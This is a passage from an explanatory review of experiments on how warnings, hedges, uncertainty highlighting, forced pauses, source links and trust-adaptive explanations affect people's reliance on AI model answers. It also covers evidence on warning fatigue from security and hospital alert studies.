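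Cabrera and colleagues found that when their system described its weaknesses on some kinds of item, people relied on it more for the items without a description. The extra reliance helped because the AI was more accurate on those items. In the invented example, unmarked answers would also be right about 99% of the time, but extra trust in them would make the ten missed errors harder to catch.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that false reassurance does more lasting damage than false alarms. Participants answered 50 questions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. For one group of 25, five of the AI's first 20 answers were confident but wrong, while for another, five were doubtful but right. The group that saw false alarms did worse at first, making good decisions 66% of the time compared with 76%. Over the last 30 questions, when the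 AI's wording matched the facts, that group recovered to 98%, while the other reached only 86%. The groups were small, and "I'm sure" is a stronger reassurance than the absence of a warning, but the result is a reason not to make the threshold for warning too strict.

### What "I'm not sure" changes

Overall, participants in Kim's experiment answered 63.9% of questions correctly with an AI that never hedged and 72.8% with one that used first-person hedges. The figure for impersonal hedges was 67.9%, not significantly higher than for no hedging. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

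The hedges came at random, so the improvement is hard to credit to well-timed warnings. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Seeing the AI express doubt now and then seems to have made them more careful throughout, so the hedges worked more like an effective general notice than a just-in-time warning.

The hedges prompted some participants to check the answers that carried them. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

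The results also allow a rough estimate of how often hedged answers must be wrong for hedging to help. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of correct responses by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right, so hedging helps only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. The impersonal wording raised the share by 15.2 points and lowered it by 11.7, which puts the threshold at about 43%. In the invented example, 30% of the flagged answers were wrong, so a first-person hedge would barely help and an impersonal one would do net harm. These estimates are imprecise, but they show how an informative warning can still make decisions worse.

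### Marks on parts of an answer

Marking the doubtful parts of a long answer could save the reader from checking everything. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 120 people to make three choices about which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The first two choices were easy for the AI, but it usually gave a wrong measurement for the third. Without highlighting, only 26% of participants made the right third choice, compared with 53% when doubtful measurements were highlighted in red and 58% when confident ones were also highlighted in green. Accuracy on the two easy choices was high in all groups.

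The highlighting worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began the third task by asking for the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with at most two of the 19 without it.

The researchers made the conditions favourable by supplying GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. As a result, errors tended to have low probabilities, there were few false alarms, and asking again reliably gave the right figure. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the highlighting chose the wrong car. The experiment shows that people can use a good signal when checking is easy, but it doesn't show that token probabilities usually provide one.

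Villavicencio and colleagues tested more realistic signals. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model. Half of the answers were again wrong. One group saw no uncertainty signals. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw each word shaded by its token probability, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

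| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading for each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Word shading significantly increased agreement with the AI by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so people were no better at telling good answers from bad. A blunt warning has the opposite effect, making people accept less of everything. One possible reason for the increased agreement is that most words in any answer are easy to predict, so only a few are shaded dark and the page may look mostly verified.

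Scoring each argument had a different drawback, because people who saw the scores did less checking. They opened a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without any marks, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio's team suggests that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability from it instead of looking elsewhere. That would help if the scores were accurate, but in this study the diagram replaced some checking without improving decisions.

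The two experiments probably had different results because their signals differed in quality and their answers were not equally easy to check. In Spatharioti's experiment, the numbers marked in red were mostly real errors, and a second query corrected them. Villavicencio's team deliberately did not pick questions on which the uncertainty scores worked well, and checking was hard. One participant who reported carefully verifying everything by web search got only half of the answers right. Bo, Wan and Anderson also tested highlighting, as one of the three measures in their 400-person comparison.

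### Warnings that explain the problem

A warning can also identify the specific problem in an answer. In a pilot study, *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025), 18 people answered 18 multiple-choice questions on American history with the help of an AI. Some of the AI's answers were sound, some had subtle errors or slanted wording, and some had obvious errors. Participants saw no warning, a standard notice like ChatGPT's, or a warning tailored to the problem in the answer.

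| Warning | Accuracy, sound answers | Accuracy, subtle errors | Accuracy, obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

The tailored warning did best, but if the three groups were equal in size, each percentage represents only 36 responses from six people. Its lead over the standard notice would then be three or four responses in each error column. The differences among the three groups were statistically significant overall (p = 0.006), but that test does not establish that the tailored warning outperformed the standard notice. People also did worse on obvious errors than on subtle ones, which suggests that the questions differed in difficulty. The effect on trust is also unclear, because the paper's abstract includes a warning about diminished trust, but in its results trust was highest in the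 tailored group.

Some participants found the warnings confusing. One wanted to know why the system didn't give the right answer if it could tell what was wrong, and another said, "I just want the correct answer." The objection is fair, because a system that can identify an error precisely can often correct the answer before anyone sees it. A tailored warning makes more sense when the system can detect a problem but not resolve it, for instance because its sources conflict.

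Cabrera and colleagues give another reason to warn people about a known weakness. Developers may lack the training data to fix it, and fixing one failure can cause others. Until it is fixed, users who know about the weakness can work around it.

Cabrera's team tested this with 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The AI was a classifier, not a generative system. For each task, one group worked alone, one had the AI's suggestions, and one had the suggestions plus a note on 10 of the 30 items. The note gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item, which was much lower than the 90% overall accuracy participants had read about.

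People corrected the AI on items with a note and relied on it more on items without one, and both changes could raise accuracy. This is closer to appropriate reliance than a general drop in trust, and participants' ratings of trust did not change significantly. Blanchard and colleagues describe the result as an improvement across all three tasks, but Cabrera's team is more cautious. The benefit was smaller when the AI's failures were already obvious, or when people knew the AI was likely to be wrong but couldn't supply the right answer, such as the name of a bird they didn't recognise.

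The team recommends short notes that tell people whether and how to override the AI. The notes should cover only common or serious failures, so that people don't start to ignore the notes. This is harder to do for a chatbot, whose users can ask about anything, than for a system that sorts images into fixed categories. It is also unclear which subjects most need such notes, because Blanchard's team found no study that had varied the subject matter to see whether people scrutinise some kinds of content more than others.

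### Signals that only say "look closely"

A signal can also mark an important moment without giving an answer. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

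Both kinds of help were better than none. Showing the best move improved the immediate move more than the flag did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The researchers think the ready-made answer interrupted the players' own thinking and left them less prepared to continue alone. The flag led to stronger play afterwards.

Flagging a critical position gave expert chess players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, probably because they could work out why the position was critical. Weaker players gained less and often needed more explicit help, since they may miss the threat even after a flag.

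Chess suits this kind of signal. Chess programs identify critical positions far more reliably than current detectors identify false sentences, so players saw few unfounded alerts. The alerts also concerned the player's own next move rather than an error in AI-written text. A doctor reading a flagged diagnosis has to resist a plausible wrong answer already on the screen, which may be harder than working out an answer from scratch.

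### Which kinds of specificity helped

More detail alone did not help. Word-by-word shading, the most detailed display in any of these experiments, made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Marking measurements in red helped in the car experiment because the decision depended on those few numbers, the marked ones were usually wrong, and people could easily ask again. Cabrera's notes also identified real weaknesses, and helped people who could supply the right answer themselves.

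The person's knowledge therefore matters as much as the warning. Experts can make good use of a general warning to look closely because they can work out what is doubtful and check it themselves. Novices need to be told both what is doubtful and how to check it. The car buyers needed no special knowledge to do better because they could check the answer with a second query. A novice who has no practical way to check can only trust the answer or give up on it, even when the warning is specific.

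There is weaker evidence for good timing than for relevance. None of these experiments showed the same specific message at different moments, and Kim's hedges improved accuracy even though they appeared at random. None tested a realistic detector on a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, where most warnings would be false alarms. Until someone does, the gains in the car experiment are best read as what highlighting can achieve when the signal is accurate.

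## Does making people pause, think first or check sources help?

Users can ignore a warning, so designers can also add friction, a deliberate pause or extra step. For example, they can make people wait for the answer, attempt the question themselves or look at a source. Some researchers call a step meant to provoke careful thinking a cognitive forcing function. The term comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch their own mistakes.

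### Three forcing steps

The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. In it, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

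In some rounds people worked alone, and in others they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the remaining rounds they faced one of three forcing steps: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
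|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, and no step did significantly better than the others. For the whole decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant. Even with a forcing step, people did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI to mislead them.

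Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also led people to reject some good advice. The averages imply that, for meals the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. They rejected a larger share of the bad advice than of the good, so they got better at telling the two apart, unlike the user who saw the blunt warning in the earlier invented example. But good advice was three times as common as bad, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

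Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for systems without them. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses the design users say they prefer may leave them more exposed to errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy mental effort to check who benefited. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier part, finding the ingredient.

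### An extra click before AI help

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a lighter step, an extra click before some participants could see a language model's answer. The 100 American participants first took a five-question quiz on each of foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. They then answered 60 multiple-choice questions on these topics, with a button that revealed the model's answer. In the friction group, anyone who had outscored the model on a topic had to click a second button to confirm that they wanted to see its answer to a question on that topic. This button also displayed their own estimated score beside the model's.

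The friction group looked at the model's answers less often on all four topics, including biology, where nobody had to make the extra click because nobody had outscored the model. Collins and colleagues suspect that people who had seen the model's low scores on other topics assumed it was weak at biology too. The group did give lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic. Adding a pause only in certain cases, such as when a user's trust is high, may therefore change behaviour in other cases as well.

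The extra click made people use the AI less but did not significantly change their accuracy. Collins and colleagues describe this as reducing over-reliance, but they counted how often people looked at an answer, not how often they accepted a wrong one. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to double-check an answer they already had. The second button also told people how they compared with the model, which may have affected their behavior more than the extra click did.

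### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Unlike a pause, which only gives people time, a source gives them something to check the answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared sources with explanations. They asked 308 Americans eight two-option factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

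Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, but did not necessarily reflect how the model had reached it. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

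The last two columns of this table, calculated from the agreement rates, show how many questions people would get right if the AI were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct if AI is right 50% of the time | Correct if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 63% |
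| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as much as when they saw neither.

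The best design depends on how often the AI is right. Sources alone did best in the experiment, but showing both would do better in daily use if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Most current chatbots are probably right more often than that on everyday questions. This calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally harmful.

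Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but ignored them and 19.5% for people who had none. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on each question and still missed most of the ones the AI got wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

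Links also made answers look more credible. In their comments, 29 participants said they had disagreed with the AI when it gave no sources. This may explain why links raised agreement with right answers even though few people opened them. Kim and colleagues caution that invented or irrelevant sources could make wrong answers look credible too.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. They suggest that software could find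 and highlight contradictions for readers, many of whom missed these.

### Who checks when checking is optional?

People seem to check sources more when someone is watching. Before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while explaining their thinking to a researcher. When sources were available, these participants opened them 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

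Designers can build verification into a chatbot to get more people to check its answers. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. It was highly conversational with some people and less so with others. Participants saw either a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button they had to click to continue, a verification button they could ignore, or none of these.

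People found the more conversational assistant more credible. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

People who choose to verify may already be more suspicious, so we can't tell from the optional button how much checking itself helped. The required button is a better test because everyone has to click it. But the assistant was always wrong, so we can't tell whether checking a correct answer would make people trust it more, or whether being asked to verify makes people doubt everything.

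Whether people check a chatbot's answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions, a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. How much they already trusted chatbots mattered more than anything about the particular answer. A required check would therefore mostly affect people who never check, and only add a click for those who always do.

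### When the output is a piece of writing

In most of the experiments so far, people picked an answer from a list. When they write with AI, they can also keep part of its text, rewrite it or mix it with their own. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied this with 34 employees of their own company. Each wrote eight replies to questions about staff policies, such as leave and travel, using a policy document and a suggested reply from an early language model. Four of the eight suggestions were false.

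The researchers tested three steps: writing a reply before seeing the AI's, reading the document first, and seeing the document with the passages most similar to the AI's reply highlighted. Each participant had one of these steps for half of the tasks.

Replies were worse when the suggestion was false, averaging 4.34 on a score built from six yes-or-no checks, compared with 5.77 when it was sound. The forcing steps did not significantly reduce this gap. There was little over-reliance to reduce, because people used text from only 13% of the false suggestions, compared with 92% of the sound ones. The same four questions always had the false suggestions, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. With 34 people split among three steps, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

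Some people added the AI's false text to a correct reply even though the two conflicted. One reply about booking a hotel for a private trip began with the AI's false assurance that the employee could use a corporate credit card, then correctly told them to use a personal one. That writer had neither accepted nor rejected the advice, so the reply doesn't fit the usual two-stage measures. People who write their own answer first can compare it with the AI's, but they don't have to choose between the two.

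Friction can direct people to the AI's plan for a piece of writing as well as to the finished draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

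People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered "what if" questions missed the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. The researchers recommend the assumption questions, but in their statistical model, which adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group with no exercise.

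A gentler approach is to show writers how much they are taking from the AI. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion for one of two tasks. One of their measures was the overlap in vocabulary:

word overlap = different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either text

On the analytical task, where the AI supplied a full answer, overlap with that answer was 0.128 for people who had seen it and 0.104 for people who hadn't. On the creative task, where the AI supplied only bullet points, the difference was negligible. Bullet points may constrain writers less than a full answer does, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

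Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as the user types, how closely a draft matches the AI text the user has consulted. They tried it with four students. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the bars that they could rely on the AI more.

A test with four people can show that the display is understandable, but not that it improves writing. The bars also measure how much a writer takes from the AI, which isn't the same as over-reliance. Copying a true sentence from the AI raises them as much as copying a false one, and rewording a false claim can lower them. The editor may be useful to students who want their work to be their own, but it doesn't help anyone find errors.

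### When there is nothing useful to check

All of these steps depend on people being able to do something useful with the extra time. Buçinca's participants often could, since people without AI found the right ingredient for about half of the meals on which the AI was wrong. But someone asking about an unfamiliar legal rule may not know enough to judge the answer, even after waiting 30 seconds. People may also slow down without making better decisions. In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) found that a more visible ChatGPT disclaimer made people take longer to respond. They interpreted this as a sign of better self-monitoring, but longer response times alone don't show that anyone caught an error.

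Looking things up doesn't always help either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers had chosen hard questions on which online sources conflict and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question was which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but the chatbot answered with a species of mosquito, which a hurried search could easily seem to confirm. The amount to check is also a problem. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking.

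People may skip checks for sensible reasons. Welzel and Vincent describe earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people rely on AI less when checking its advice takes less effort than doing the task themselves. The same reasoning gives a simple test of when a check is worthwhile:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

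Suppose a mistake would take an hour to fix and a check catches half of all errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking an answer saves 1.5 minutes on average, so it is only worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If 30% are wrong, the limit rises to 9 minutes. A check that can't reveal the error isn't worth doing, however serious the mistake would be.

Supporters of friction can accept this and still argue for friction that is proportionate to the risk and leads people to evidence. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forcing steps only when the AI's confidence is not high. That would spare people many pointless interruptions, but it relies on the same imperfect risk signals as just-in-time warnings and would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence. Designers can judge how much harm a mistake would do more easily than how likely it is. They can require a check for a drug dose but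 not for a film recommendation, without knowing which answers are wrong.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that users must be able to see whether a source supports the specific claim, and that a system should tell them what to do about a limitation instead of just stating that it is uncertain. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it fits Kim's study, in which most people who opened a link to check a wrong answer still got the question wrong. A link to the exact sentence would be quicker to check than three links to whole pages.

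Automatically finding the right passage to show users is difficult. One participant in Ashktorab's study complained that the highlighting almost never marked the part of the document that contained the answer. A required check that leads users to the wrong passage wastes their time and may reassure them about a false answer. If no good evidence is available, sending the question to someone qualified to answer it would be more useful than making the user pause.

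## Do warnings wear off, and does adapting them to the user help?

Warning fatigue, in which people start to ignore repeated or unfounded warnings, takes time to develop. Most experiments on chatbot warnings last a single session, which is too short to detect it. The best evidence comes from computer security and hospital software, where people have seen frequent warnings for years.

### Three weeks of security warnings

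Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 American university students for 15 weekdays. Each day the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. A quiz confirmed that the students knew these rules. The researchers ran the store and had checked the apps, but told the students the store was unaffiliated so that the danger would seem real.

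At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw a warning that kept changing its appearance refused 76%. Refusals fell in both groups even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

The students still cared about the permissions. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones. Some may have relaxed because nothing bad had happened after they broke the rules. A smaller experiment, in which 15 people looked at warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days, suggests that attention also fades. The average number of times their eyes settled on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the last.

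Warnings regained some of their effect after a break. In the app store, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when the warning came after a day or more without any, though that estimate is imprecise. This favours just-in-time warnings over a notice on every answer, provided the system doesn't show them too often.

Fatigue can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-scan experiment, describes how people who are used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings. Giving the warnings a different look, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the problem. People may therefore respond less to a chatbot warning that looks like the rest of the interface, even if they have rarely seen it.

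Even so, people heed many familiar warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million real browser warnings, found that Firefox users clicked through a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and Chrome users clicked through a quarter. But Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings that a site's secure connection had a problem, according to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). The researchers thought that users were either ignoring valid warnings or seeing so many invalid ones that they had stopped paying attention. General weariness with warnings can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome users responded so differently to the two kinds.

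### Too many alerts, or too familiar?

Hospital software alerts doctors to problems such as two drugs that may interact badly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. But overriding an alert doesn't always mean ignoring it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, most often saying that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Unless they were just picking a convenient reason from a list, many of them had read the alert and acted on it.

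Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians get more alerts than they can sort through, and the other is desensitisation, where a particular alert loses its effect as they get used to it. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

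The results mostly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. For example, an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder and to about 10% with two. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of those reminders were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

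This study only observed differences between clinicians, so those who received more reminders may also have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Overload also can't easily explain the decline in the app store, where students saw only a few warnings a day. Overload and desensitisation are probably both real. Showing fewer warnings reduces overload, and varying their appearance slows desensitisation.

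Some hospitals have tried adapting alerts to the individual. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses them accordingly. Single-site studies have shown that this is feasible. But software trained on a doctor's overrides could also learn her bad habits and hide the alerts she wrongly dismisses.

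### What is known about chatbots

No one has yet shown that warnings on chatbot answers wear off in the same way. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which deals with manipulative AI conversations, takes its evidence on fatigue from security research. It also says that researchers rarely test whether protective interfaces change people's later decisions. Todkar attributes weak responses in a small survey to "banner blindness", but each person saw only about ten short texts in one sitting, so the survey could not have detected an effect that builds up over weeks.

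A general notice such as ChatGPT's never changes and people see it constantly, and these are the features that did worst in the app store. It is reasonable to expect fatigue, but how much is unknown.

Longer studies of chatbot users are possible. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on people a year after they took part in a five-week experiment, but it concerns social and emotional use, not warnings. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews also argue that researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions, as opposed to single decisions.

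### How trust changes with use

As users pay less attention to a warning, their trust in the AI also changes. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), early automation researchers studied how experience with a machine brings people's trust into line with its reliability, a process they called trust calibration. It works only if people notice the machine's errors and give them enough weight.

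In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight people give to errors. 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with the researchers making it fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The system drew a random price and charged it only if the bid was at least as high, so participants did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them.

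| Errors seen | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is calculated from the reward, not measured in the experiment. People bid less after seeing more errors, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted that it would work as well for them. That doubt doesn't fully explain the small drop, because if everyone had expected to succeed 60% as often as the tool had in the demonstration, bids would have fallen by 12 cents, from 27 to 15.

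Participants also didn't seem to treat failure on an easy task as a worse sign than failure on a hard one. Those who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw it fail on the most complex bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These participants saw a summary of the tool's errors, which chatbot users don't get. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that smooth everyday use raises reliance faster than is warranted. Each satisfactory answer makes people a little less likely to check the next one, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. They call the growing gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt", and warn that it may go unnoticed until an error matters.

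Arithmetic makes the argument plausible. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and its errors are independent, about 55% of users will get no wrong answers in their first 30. Users who miss an error will count it as another right answer. But Kasneci and Kasneci support the claim only with a schematic graph and give no measurements of reliance over time.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that repeated conversation alone may not build much trust. A helpful assistant persuaded people 67% of the time when they got feedback on their answers. The researchers think this rate may simply reflect people's knowledge of the assistant's good record combined with its general persuasiveness. People's confidence in their own answers made a large difference. In the final rounds without feedback, AI models changed people's minds 89% of the time when people had started with low confidence, and 44% of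 the time in a separate experiment where people had started with high confidence.

People also react differently to errors they do notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. One participant wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. These are self-reported attitudes, which may not match behaviour. But if they are roughly right, the same warning will reach some users who trust the AI too much and others who barely trust it.

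### Stepping in only when trust is extreme

A trust-adaptive intervention is meant to deal with this by treating the two groups differently. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea most directly in *Adjust for Trust*. Each participant made 30 two-stage decisions in a row, with an AI recommendation that included a confidence percentage. After each decision, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

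Lay people with university degrees answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed written cases with four options. In most of the experiments, the AI was a simulation that was right 71% of the time when its confidence was well calibrated. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, so they had good reason not to follow the AI automatically.

Without any intervention, the doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

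The researchers then tested two kinds of written explanation. If trust was below 5, the participant saw three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If trust was above 8, the participant saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Other groups saw the same kind of explanation every time, or never. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

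When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, the counter-reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Using both in the same session improved accuracy more than using either alone.

Showing explanations every time worked less well. Constant supporting reasons lowered the doctors' accuracy, and in one version of the science task they made people with low trust reject more good advice. Constant counter-reasons generally helped less than adaptive ones, and when the AI was overconfident, they left people with high trust worse off than no intervention did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who were always shown supporting reasons saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them. They also suggest that people examine counter-reasons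 less closely when they see them every time, which would be a form of warning fatigue, but they did not measure attention.

On the science questions, a forced ten-second wait after the recommendation, with no explanation, also reduced over-reliance when trust was above 8. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the recommendation when trust was below 5, did not help. No group had to wait every time, so this experiment can't show whether an adaptive pause is better than a constant one.

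### The test with a real language model

The last experiment replaced the simulation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Sixty lay people took part, and half of them used the adaptive version. The model answered each question ten times, recommended its most common answer and displayed that answer's share of the ten as its confidence. The supporting reasons and counter-reasons came from the same ten attempts, so participants saw no counter-reason if all ten agreed.

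| When | Measure | No intervention | Trust-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5 or above 8 | Final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Trust below 5 | Good advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
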